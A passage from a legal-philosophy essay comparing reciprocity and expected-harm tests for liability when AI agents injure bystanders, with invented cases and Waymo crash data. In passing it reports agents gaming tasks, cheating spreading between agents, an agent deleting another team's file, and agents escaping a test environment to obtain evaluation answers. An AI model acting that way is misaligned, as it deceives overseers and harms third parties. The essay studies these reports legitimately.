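Fletcher's partial answer is that the victim's right depends only on what the victim was doing when injured and on the risk the defendant created. The homeowner under the flight path may well own a car and could one day run over the pilot, but Fletcher ignores this and compares only the risks from the house and the plane. On this approach, a court needs to consider only what Ben was doing when he and the robot collided. If he was walking to the shop, he imposed no comparable risk in return, so the comparison is 4 to 0. If he was driving, his driving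 counts.

This rule would be workable, but it does not fit everything Fletcher says. He lets one family's dog offset another family's children, although the children may be asleep when the dog bites. Under what is probably the best reconstruction, a court compares the activities that brought the two parties together, against a background of household risks that almost everyone creates. Driving is common enough that someone could argue for including it in that background, which would bring back the 4 to 5. The reconstruction therefore narrows the choice but does not remove it.

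A defender of reciprocity can also reply that courts often make imprecise classifications, such as which animals are wild and which accidents are of a foreseeable kind, and nobody concludes that the law of animals is incoherent. This answers a complaint about vague boundaries, but Hurd's complaint is that several categories are available, that they give opposite answers, and that no fact about the world favours one of them. A judge needs a reason to choose one, and the purpose of the test supplies some. However, two ideas in Fletcher about that purpose conflict here. If the test protects people's security, the type of injury should matter more than the mechanism, because a broken ankle is just as bad when a human driver causes it. That counts against a category as narrow as "automated actions." But if people lose their claims only by taking part in a risky practice, Ben's driving should reduce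 his claims against other drivers and not affect his claim against Ann.

A practical safeguard is to make the comparison using every category that someone could seriously defend. The answer hardly changes for the potter, because even if her van counts since it might hit a cart, one van is a small danger compared with a fleet. The answer in Shambaugh's case is just as stable. In Ann and Ben's case, the answer depends on the category, and a judge who decides it should say so openly and explain the choice of category.

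The rival expected-harm test also needs categories. To estimate the chance that a cart will hit something, someone has to decide whether to use the record for all carts, carts in the rain, or loaded carts on wet corners. Fletcher makes a related point about foreseeability. Lawyers who weigh costs against benefits leave out unforeseeable consequences, which he thinks makes the calculation look more precise than it is. But the expected-harm test uses categories only to estimate probabilities. It adds up all the harms, so nobody has to decide whether a car's risk is enough like a snow robot's to cancel it. The reciprocity test needs categories both to estimate risks and to compare them, so on this point Hurd's objection is stronger against it than against the expected-harm test.

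### Whose knowledge fixes the probabilities

Hurd denies that a figure like Ann's 4 in a million can be a fact about the robot. If physical laws determine events, at least at the scale of robots and ankles, then each event has a probability of either one or zero. She quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Crocker on a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch. Given the exact state of the world beforehand, that bullet could never have hit. On this view, we speak of risk only because we don't know enough to predict what will happen.

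Hurd therefore argues that every risk depends on a standpoint, and that an all-knowing observer would see no risks. The defendant and the victim know different things, and she sees no reason to judge either by what the other knew. A court also cannot judge each by their own knowledge and compare the results, because the two figures would not measure the same thing. The remaining option is an independent standpoint, but Hurd asks why it should have any moral force. A court that used one could classify the defendant as a one-sided risk-taker based on information that neither party had.

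This matters less for driving than it seems to. Hurd accepts that frequencies can be objective in a sense, as when past records show that clouds of a certain type bring rain 10% of the time. Car accidents are so well documented that an insurer, a driver and a pedestrian who all consulted the records would arrive at similar figures, provided they agreed on the category.

A new agent has no such record. The developer of Ann's robot may estimate from its trials that the danger to Ben is 1 in a million. Ben, who has read about a robot that ran into a pram, may reasonably estimate 40 in a million. Perhaps five winters of use will show that it was 4 in a million, but nobody has that figure yet. Ben's driving imposes a risk of 5 in a million on Ann. The robot's risk to Ben is smaller than that on the developer's estimate, eight times as great on Ben's, and about equal on the figure from five winters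 of use.

Testing reduces this disagreement slowly. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if n trials produce no injury, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the yearly danger to a person in Ben's position is no more than 4 in a million, someone would need about 750,000 person-years of exposure without an injury. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, and it will be debatable whether the old record still applies. In an extreme case, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh rotated the underlying models, and the agent could rewrite the file that defined its personality. The operator did not know when some of the file's more combative lines had appeared.

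Incident reports do not show how often agents harm bystanders. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. The complaints are unverified, and most of them probably come from users rather than bystanders. Above all, the collection does not show how many agents ran without incident, so it cannot be used to calculate an incident rate.

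Fletcher's separation of right from excuse offers an answer to Hurd. Fletcher calls the honking in the fog an unreasonable risk, so he must be judging it with more information than the man who honked had. The man's ignorance matters only as an excuse. A court can therefore find that Ann's risk was one-sided without implying that she should have known, which removes much of the unfairness that worries Hurd.

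The better-informed standpoint still needs a limit, because by the time of the trial everyone knows that the robot hit Ben, and a court that used this knowledge would put the probability at one. A sensible limit would let the court use everything learned since about similar robots, but not the details that made this particular accident inevitable. This limit is a convention, but so is the reasonable person's standpoint in negligence law. Anyone who rejects all invented standpoints has to give up ordinary negligence law too. The expected-harm test also requires choosing a standpoint, because it multiplies a harm by its probability and someone has to decide whose probability to use.

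A court also has to decide who should lose when evidence is missing. Unlike the developer, Ben cannot test Ann's robot. Yao proposes that if a party controlled an agent's logs and they are missing or selective, a court may draw an inference against that party or shift the burden of proof to it. The same rule could apply to estimates of risk. A developer that wants the court to accept a risk of 1 in a million would have to produce the trials behind that figure. If it refused, the court could assume that the risk was greater than any Ben imposed in return.

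### What happens as more people run agents

Even if a court agrees on the category and the figures, the comparison may change as more people use agents. Suppose that a share p of the population runs one agent each, and that each agent creates a total risk r, spread evenly over everyone. In a population of N people, pN agents each give every person a risk of r/N, so everyone receives a total risk of pr. Each user also imposes a risk of r, while non-users impose none.

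Any two users impose equal risk on each other, however rare agents are, because each exposes the other to r/N. But when agents are rare, almost all the danger they create falls on people who have none. As p approaches 1, users as a group bear nearly as much risk as they impose. In the table, r is 20 injuries a year for every million agents, and the city has a million people.

| Share of people running agents | Yearly risk to each person, per million | A user's imposed risk minus received risk, per million | Expected injuries to non-users each year |
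|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 1.8 |

The last column shows the one-sided injuries, which come to p(1 − p)r per head of population. This total is greatest when half the population runs agents. It then declines, but only because fewer non-users are left, and each of them is in more danger than before. Someone without an agent faces 90 times as much risk when 90% of the city has one as when 1% does. An official who watched only the total would wrongly think that the problem was going away.

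Fletcher worries about this group. He asks whether everyone or just half the community must engage in crop dusting before the risk becomes reciprocal. One "tempting solution," he says, is to treat the risk as automatically one-sided for anyone who does not take part. But this gains less than it seems to, he observes, because non-participants do other things, and someone still has to decide whether the risks from those offset the risk from crop dusting. Ben's driving raises the same problem.

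The tempting solution still seems better than letting the majority set the baseline. If a risk became reciprocal for everyone once most people created it, non-users would lose their claims at about the time when they most needed them. Nothing in their own conduct would have changed, so on Fletcher's account they would have waived nothing. Even in his textile district, a family with a cottage and no reservoir should be able to recover when a mill owner's reservoir bursts. (In American law, common usage can defeat such a claim, but that is a separate legal condition and not a consequence of the reciprocity test.)

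The formula also assumes that r stays the same as p grows, but agents that meet one another may behave differently from agents that work alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating, defined as passing an automated check without properly doing the task, spreads between them. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not measure injuries to outsiders, but if dangerous shortcuts spread in the same way, r would rise with p, and the risk to non-users would grow faster than the number of agents. However, r could also fall, since developers with more agents in use will discover faults sooner.

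Risks are also spread unevenly. A maintainer of a popular software library deals with far more coding agents than a potter does, and someone who lives beside a delivery depot meets more carts. The estimate pr is too low for these people. A court would do better to estimate the exposure of people in the victim's position than to use a national average.

### Whether there is a normal level of agent risk

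As with two drivers, one user's claim against another succeeds only if the other user's agent was abnormally dangerous, so deciding the claim requires some idea of how much danger is normal.

The available figures on how often agents cheat vary widely. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios and 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If human drivers differed by a factor of almost 80 in how often they ignored the rules, it would be hard to say what counts as driving in the customary way.

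Cheating on tasks, however, is not a measure of harm to bystanders. An agent that tampers with its own score may hurt nobody except the user who wanted the work done, and the grocer's agent broke the pots while doing its job honestly. Some cheating does affect other people. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, so in that case an attempt to cheat on a test harmed an outside company. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about what a model will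 do when the stakes are higher. That may well be right, and it would justify testing a model with a high score more carefully before it drives a cart, but we cannot work out from the 62.8% figure how many people the model would injure.

The rates also depend on who measures them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency, NIST, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A court could not safely treat the average of such figures as the normal level of risk.

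The test might work better if it were applied to how people run their agents. Yao points out that some coding agents already ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, and proposes that any agent should get confirmation before it does anything irreversible or anything that affects third parties. If that became standard practice, a user who switched the confirmations off would create more danger than other users, and nobody would need exact probabilities to show it. The operator who told MJ Rathbun to respond without asking would be an obvious example.

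But custom can be a poor guide. Hurd notes that speeding on Californian freeways and using a phone at the wheel may be so common that the drivers who do it endanger one another equally, and Fletcher's test would then find no negligence between them. Similarly, if most users let their agents act without supervision, the resulting risk could become normal, and users injured by one another's agents would have no claim under the test.

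Bystanders are better protected against this, because their baseline is everyday life in the wider community. The potter only has to show that the carts exposed her to more danger than neighbours ordinarily create for one another, even if the grocer's agent was no worse than other agents. Other users' low standards could hurt her claim only if a court came to regard badly supervised agents as part of everyday life.

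## Testing the same agent by expected harm

Economic analysis of tort law usually relies on the expected-harm test. Geistfeld (2014) explains in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* that the aim is first to give people a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and then to spread the remaining risk so that it is cheap to insure.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand stated his formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under the formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L).

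Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to open and close the sluice gates of a small dam. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will open them at the wrong moment and flood a business park downstream, causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. For $50,000 a year, the company could have an engineer monitor the agent at night, which would cut the chance of a flood to 0.6% and the expected loss by $40,000. Monitoring costs more than it saves, so the company is not negligent if it goes without the engineer, and the businesses in the park bear the loss if a flood comes.

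The $50,000 should be compared with the $40,000 of expected harm that the engineer would prevent, not with the full $100,000, because $60,000 would remain even with the engineer on duty. P must therefore be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. The totals confirm the result, since the yearly cost is $100,000 without monitoring and $110,000 with it.

The answer is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If the engineer would in fact cut the chance of a flood to 0.4%, monitoring would save $60,000 and omitting it would be negligent. For a new agent, a court may have trouble telling 0.4% from 0.6%.

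### Care and activity level

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do an activity from how much they do it. Negligence and strict liability can lead to the same level of care but different amounts of activity.

Under strict liability, the power company pays for every flood, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year. It still won't spend $50,000 on monitoring to save $40,000. If monitoring cost $30,000, the company would buy it under strict liability to cut its expected payments by $40,000, and under negligence to avoid being at fault and having to pay for any flood.

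Suppose the agent earns the company $80,000 a year before any compensation. Under negligence, the company keeps the $80,000 and runs the agent, while the businesses downstream bear the $100,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, the company would lose $20,000 a year on average, so it would switch the agent off. If nobody else benefits from the agent, switching it off is the better result, because the agent's expected harm exceeds its earnings.

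Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the choice of route negligent. If drivers were strictly liable, this one would have to weigh the view against the added risk. But Shavell also noted that under strict liability, victims who always receive full compensation have no reason to limit their own activity, such as building on a flood plain.

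Greater care and greater activity can have opposite effects on expected harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving driverless vehicles in the United States fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the miles driven grew about 3.3-fold. On those figures, the total number of incidents nearly doubled even though each mile became safer. Some of the fall in the rate may reflect a change in reporting, since regulators raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Many of the extra miles may have replaced human driving, so the growth in incidents does not show that the extra driving was harmful overall.

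### Benefits the deployer cannot charge for

Suppose the agent also releases water in dry weeks, which saves farms along the river $60,000 a year. The company cannot charge for this, because the water flows past every farm whether or not the farmer has paid. The agent now produces $140,000 of benefit and $100,000 of expected harm a year. But under strict liability, the company still compares its own $80,000 benefit with the $100,000 and switches the agent off, which loses $40,000 a year in net value.

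This is Ramakrishnan's central argument against a general rule of strict liability for AI. Such a rule makes developers pay for all the harm they cause even when they cannot collect all the benefit, and general-purpose models are especially likely to produce benefits that their developers cannot charge for. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. Having to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified would align the developer's interest more closely with the public's.

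One reply comes from *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 English case in which sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a hayrick. In the passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the judge reasoned that someone who profits from a dangerous machine ought to pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits will not cover the damage, the machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." By that reasoning, the power company should switch off its agent.

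Ramakrishnan answers that liability affects not only whether a product reaches the market, but also which customers a developer serves and what its model will do for them. He adds that liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines off the market or held back their production. These are good reasons to expect strict liability to suppress some valuable activity, but they do not explain why the flooded businesses should pay for the farmers' water. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law may sometimes have to refuse injured people redress so that others keep such benefits.

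Geistfeld explains that under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully, whether or not they do. The power company and the farmers gain $140,000 between them, so they could cover the $100,000 and still be $40,000 ahead. In Geistfeld's own example, a community of 100 people chooses between two liability rules. The first makes everyone better off by 1 unit of welfare. The second makes 99 people better off by 1.1 units and one person worse off by 8. A planner who looks only at total welfare chooses the second rule, because it yields 100.9 units rather than 100, even though everyone would have agreed to the first.

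Another reply is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits, as Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil have proposed. With a subsidy of $60,000 for the water it releases in dry weeks, the power company would receive $140,000 and expect to pay out $100,000. It would therefore run the agent and compensate the flooded businesses.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme for general-purpose AI, because its uses are too varied and unpredictable. A general subsidy would also leave individual decisions distorted. Suppose a user asks a model for code that probably has a harmless purpose but could be used in an attack. If the developer would be strictly liable for an attack, refusing costs it less than answering, however large its general subsidy. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would change this.

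This objection is much weaker for an agent with one job. Officials could measure the water the dam releases in dry weeks and pay for it. They could do the same almost as easily for the grocer's carts, if the carts produced any benefit the grocer could not charge for.

### Misuse and insurance

General-purpose models can also do harm through other people's choices. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into databases and steals someone's cryptocurrency. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. If the original developer were strictly liable for every harm its model helped cause, it would have to pay in both cases. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

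These examples count against making developers liable for every harm that results from their models. They are a weaker argument against liability for a company that runs an agent itself, like the power company, because nobody else's wrongdoing comes between the agent's decision and the flood. A rule could hold deployers strictly liable for what their agents do and hold the developer of a misused model liable only for negligence.

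The wide range of possible misuse also makes a general-purpose model hard to insure. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused, for a similar reason, to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for other firms' defective products that contain them. In the dam example, an insurer that trusted the 1% figure could cover the company for a little over $100,000 a year, but one that feared a 3% chance would charge more than $300,000. Strict liability would then stop even an agent that earned its owner $250,000. The problem should ease for single-purpose agents as they build a record, but a general-purpose model's record may not help insurers predict much about its next use.

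### When running the agent is itself careless

So far the example has assumed that a court applying negligence law looks only at precautions such as monitoring. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil thinks this focus on precautions is a basic limitation of negligence in AI cases. If nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

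Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone*, where Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

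If he is right, we can also apply the Hand formula to the decision to run the dam agent. In the first version of the example, switching it off would sacrifice $80,000 to prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so running it is negligent. In the second version, where the farmers benefit, switching it off would sacrifice $140,000, so running it is not negligent. The formula therefore favors the option with the greater net value in both versions, while strict liability without a subsidy does so only in the first.

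To use the formula this way, a court would have to know the company's profits and what the water was worth to every farmer. Under strict liability, the court needs neither figure, because the company makes the comparison itself. Judges may also be more willing to decide whether a company should have released an agent at all than whether it should have run 400 copies instead of 500. Ramakrishnan's reply is therefore strongest for an agent that nobody should have released. Strict liability is still better at controlling the scale of an activity that is acceptable in moderation.

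### Deployers that cannot pay

Both rules work less well when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose the power company has only $2 million and monitoring costs $15,000. Under strict liability, its expected payments are 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. Monitoring would reduce them to $12,000, saving only $8,000, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, monitoring would remove its liability and save the full $20,000, so the company buys it. Ramakrishnan argues on this basis that negligence can encourage more care when bankruptcy is possible. Strict liability also loses its effect on activity level, because an agent that earns $80,000 is worth running if its owner expects to pay out only $20,000.

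The advantage of negligence has a limit. If monitoring cost $30,000, it would still prevent $40,000 of harm, but the company would not buy it under either rule. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% risk, and a $200 million programme would leave 0.1%. The better programme would prevent $1.8 billion in expected harm for an extra $190 million. But avoiding liability is worth at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, to the developer, so it will choose the cheaper programme if it cares only about expected cost. Ramakrishnan nevertheless believes that negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose the better one. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms larger than it could pay for, which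 is one argument for regulating such agents in advance.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless cars now have a long enough record to test both approaches on real figures. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the largest set. Its latest figures, which Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate was 95% lower for crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% lower for injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo does not yet have enough mileage to compare deaths separately.

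Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and counts them regardless of fault. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff. The human rate also includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

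Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, offer a check that is only partly independent, because they had to rely on Waymo's mileage data. They read descriptions of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

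This study includes only one Waymo crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists, so it shows little about the risk to these bystanders. The true crash rate for cyclists could be well below the human rate or more than three times as high. Waymo's own figures, from more than five times the mileage, show 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring the harm a car does to other people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Swiss Re and Waymo of third-party claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

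Strong evidence indicates that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same places. This evidence does not extend to other companies' cars, because these comparisons are possible only for operators that publish their mileage, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

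The expected-harm test therefore favours replacing human drivers with these cars, unless cheaper fares lead to much more driving. Teoh and colleagues note that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to erase it, but that is the wrong comparison, because the benefit depends on how many human-driven miles the cars replace. On Waymo's rates, each replaced mile reduces risk enough to offset about 4.6 additional driverless miles. A robotaxi trip that replaces a human-driven one therefore clearly reduces expected harm, even if the car drives some distance empty to reach its passenger, but a trip that replaces a train journey may increase it.

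### An empty car and the driver it hits

Teoh and colleagues studied 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and the Waymo was empty in 31 of them. Of those 31 crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when the Waymo was occupied. The researchers call this a statistical bias, since some of the difference in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars and not from better driving, but they accept that it may also be a real benefit to the population. Waymo doubts that empty cars explain much of its advantage, because its rate of crashes in which an airbag went off was also 82% lower, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

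An empty car does better on the expected-harm test because it carries nobody who could be hurt, but the same fact can make its risk one-sided under the reciprocity test. Two people who drive towards each other on a narrow road each endanger the other's life. If one of the cars is empty, the remaining driver can still be killed, but she can only damage the operator's property. On this reading, the empty car's risk is greater in degree and different in order from hers, so she has a right to compensation if it injures her, even if it was far less likely to hit her than a human driver would have been.

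The operator can answer that she joined the community of risk of all motorists and accepted the ordinary dangers of traffic. A car with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, on roads where the usual rate is 3.77, adds less than its share to those dangers. The 0.67 figure overstates the danger the car creates, because it includes crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Fletcher's view of ordinary driving supports this answer, since he requires one motorist to compensate another only for exceeding the normal risk.

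But the operator cannot use average human driving as the norm, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, whose risks Fletcher would treat as excessive. A car only slightly safer than average might still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's margin is probably large enough that it would be safer than those drivers too, but these figures do not include that comparison.

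A safer-than-normal car also does not make the risk mutual. A driver faces less danger from it than from another person's car, but she accepted the danger from other people's cars as part of an exchange in which they were exposed too. The operator of an empty car cannot be hurt in a crash. The operator's case is stronger when the car carries a passenger, because then people in both vehicles can be hurt. It is weakest against pedestrians, because Fletcher treats motoring as a one-sided risk to them whether or not anyone is in the car.

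The table shows the four combinations of results from the two tests. Expected harm is low if the way the agent is run passes the expected-harm test, and high if it fails. Each cell also shows which test, applied as a rule of liability, would make the deployer pay for an injury, assuming the deployer has no excuse.

| | Mutual risk | One-sided risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low expected harm** | Slow delivery carts that two neighbouring warehouses run past each other's doors: neither test | An empty driverless taxi that injures a pedestrian despite every worthwhile precaution: reciprocity only |
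| **High expected harm** | Drones that two farms fly too fast over each other's yards, when a cheap speed limit would prevent most crashes: expected harm only | An agent that publishes false accusations against strangers, when a brief human check would stop them: both tests |

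## Which test to follow when they disagree

The two tests give different answers about the farms' drones and the empty taxi. The drones are the easier case, because a cheap speed limit would leave both farms safer and neither has much reason to object to a rule that encourages one. If the empty taxi breaks a pedestrian's leg, anyone who wants the operator to pay has to explain why it matters that the risk was one-sided when the expected harm was already as low as it could reasonably be.

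### Fletcher's complaint about innocent losers

Fletcher draws part of his explanation from a bigamy case. In 1844, Chief Justice Shaw upheld the conviction of a Mrs. Mash, who had remarried sincerely believing that her missing husband was dead. Shaw accepted that she was not to blame, but he thought the good order of society required the conviction. Six years later, he decided the case of the two fighting dogs and the injured eye, which made it harder for accident victims to recover damages. Fletcher sees the same outlook in both decisions, because he thinks a judge who will convict a blameless woman to deter others is also likely to leave people injured by useful activities without compensation.

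He objects that nobody can fairly expect a person to give up her health, property or liberty just because other people would gain more than she loses. Damages are in effect a tax on useful activities. If the tax would harm the economy too much, he would subsidise the business or set up a public compensation scheme rather than leave the victims unpaid.

The comparison with Mrs. Mash has limits. The state condemned Mrs. Mash, but a court that leaves the pedestrian to pay her own medical bills condemns nobody. Someone also has to pay those bills, and the taxi's operator was no more careless than the pedestrian. If it is unfair to make an innocent party pay, it might be just as unfair to charge the operator. Fletcher therefore needs a difference between the two, and he says the operator endangered the pedestrian while she did not endanger the operator.

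A defender of the expected-harm test can also deny that anyone sacrificed the pedestrian. Before anyone knows whom the taxis will hit, every pedestrian has a reason to want them on the road, if they are as safe as Waymo's. The taxis had lowered this woman's own chance of injury. That is a good argument for letting them run, but a poor one for leaving her unpaid. In advance, she would have preferred taxis that pay for injuries, unless the payments made rides so expensive that many more people kept driving themselves.

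### Hurd's moral objections

Hurd doubts that one-sided risk can justify making anyone pay. As she reads Fletcher, the wrong is imposing the risk. A man who keeps an ocelot has an unfair advantage from the day he brings it home until the day he leaves the gate open and it mauls a child. A law based on this idea would tax him for every day he owned the animal, regardless of the mauling.

That would be strange in the case of the grocer's carts. Suppose each of a thousand shops on their route has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $6,000 worth of stock. The grocer would owe every shop $6 a year. It would owe the potter the same $6 even in the year a cart destroyed her work, because she had faced the same risk as everyone else. The grocer would pay about $6,000 in an average year, just as it would if it compensated the victims, but almost all of the money would go to people who had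 lost nothing.

Fletcher can reply that his principle requires the risk both to be one-sided and to injure someone. Hurd considers the second condition artificial, but Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, offers a reason for it. In the film *The Deer Hunter*, a prisoner plays Russian roulette with three bullets in the gun because it is his only chance of escape. He has a good reason to risk killing himself, but not to kill himself. Likewise, the grocer's good reason to send out the carts was not a reason to break the potter's bowls, and the breakage still calls for repair.

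Papayannis also discusses an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which two people called Fate and Fortune are equally careless but only Fate hurts anyone. Some theorists think Fate was merely unlucky, but Papayannis thinks the two did quite different things, because only Fate harmed somebody. By his reasoning, if two companies run agents with the same fault and only one agent deletes a stranger's files, only that agent's company owes the stranger anything.

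This reply keeps the requirement of harm but changes the role of reciprocity. People who suffer harm have a claim to repair, which they lose if they were taking part in the same exchange of risks. The one-sided risk is therefore no longer the wrong for which the defendant pays. The theory then depends on Fletcher's idea of waiver, and it requires an explanation of why people who join in a risk give up their claim.

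Hurd's second objection concerns risks that come to nothing. If someone walks under a heavy safe that is hanging over the pavement, never learns about it, and the safe never falls, Hurd sees no way in which that person's life has gone worse. Freedom from harm is a real good, she argues, but freedom from an unknown risk that never materialises is not. She would let criminal law deal with people who take blameworthy risks and reserve tort law for those who cause harm. (She notes that the philosopher Jules Coleman once defended an opposing view, his "annulment theory," and later abandoned it.)

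She is probably right about the safe, and a court can agree with her without difficulty, because only injured people will ask it for damages. Her argument doesn't cover risks that people know about. A potter who sees heavy carts go past all day may keep her door shut in August or move her best work to the back of the shop, and she bears those burdens even if no cart ever slides. The argument applies better to agents that work out of sight. If an agent almost publishes a stranger's medical records and the stranger never finds out, it is hard to say what the deployer should compensate her for. A regulator could still penalise the deployer, just as the law punishes reckless driving even when nobody is hit.

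Hurd's third objection, which uses the example of the umbrella taken by mistake, is that an excuse should not let anyone keep an unjust gain. But Fletcher bases the victim's claim on the loss. If he based it on the gain, the grocer would owe the potter only what it saved by exposing her to the carts, perhaps a few dollars, instead of the $6,000 she lost. Hurd herself points out that an airline gains nothing when its plane crashes, unlike the shipowner in Duluth, whose ship survived by battering the dock.

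There may be a better argument against Fletcher's excuses. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, imagines a man who reasonably but mistakenly believes you are attacking him and is about to hurt you to defend himself. Although he is innocent, you may defend yourself, even if your only defence is to throw his chest containing £10,000 at him. Steel asks why, if you may impose that cost on him to prevent the harm, you may not take the £10,000 afterwards to undo it.

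By the same reasoning, the potter could kick over a sliding cart to save her bowls, even if the grocer could not have foreseen the accident. If she may wreck an $800 cart to prevent the damage, she should be able to claim at least $800 if she is too slow to prevent it. The argument supports a claim only up to the value of the property she could properly have destroyed in defence, which may be less than her full loss.

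Adam Slavny defends a similar idea in *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023). Fornaroli rejects it in *Making Up for What?*, a review of the book. Fornaroli thinks an innocent person who threatens harm is like a bystander who happens to be well placed to prevent it. If someone else could prevent twice as much harm for slightly more money, that person may be the one who ought to act. Steel's argument is therefore not enough to show that every innocent injurer must pay. But companies that run AI agents choose to run them and profit from doing so, and these may be better reasons to make them pay.

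### Who could have avoided the risk, and who gained from it

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, considers fairness, standing and causation as grounds for Fletcher's test and concludes that it has no compelling moral basis. He argues that two other facts override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity distributes its benefits. Fornaroli explains that these become two principles in Slavny's later book. Under the Benefit Principle, people share the cost of an accident in proportion to what they gain from the activity that caused it. Under the Avoidance Principle, the cost falls on the party who could have avoided the risk more cheaply.

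An invented case shows how both principles might apply to an AI agent. A waste company uses an agent to drive its rubbish lorries, which collect from a town of 5,000 households and pass through a village on the way to the tip. The agent saves $1 million a year. The company keeps $700,000, and the town council passes on the other $300,000 as lower local charges, or $60 per household. The village gets nothing. People in both places are bystanders, because they have no contract with the company and don't give the agent its tasks.

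A lorry knocks down a garden wall worth $9,000, despite every worthwhile precaution. In either place, the owner gets nothing under the expected-harm test, but she gets $9,000 under the reciprocity test because garden walls do not endanger lorries.

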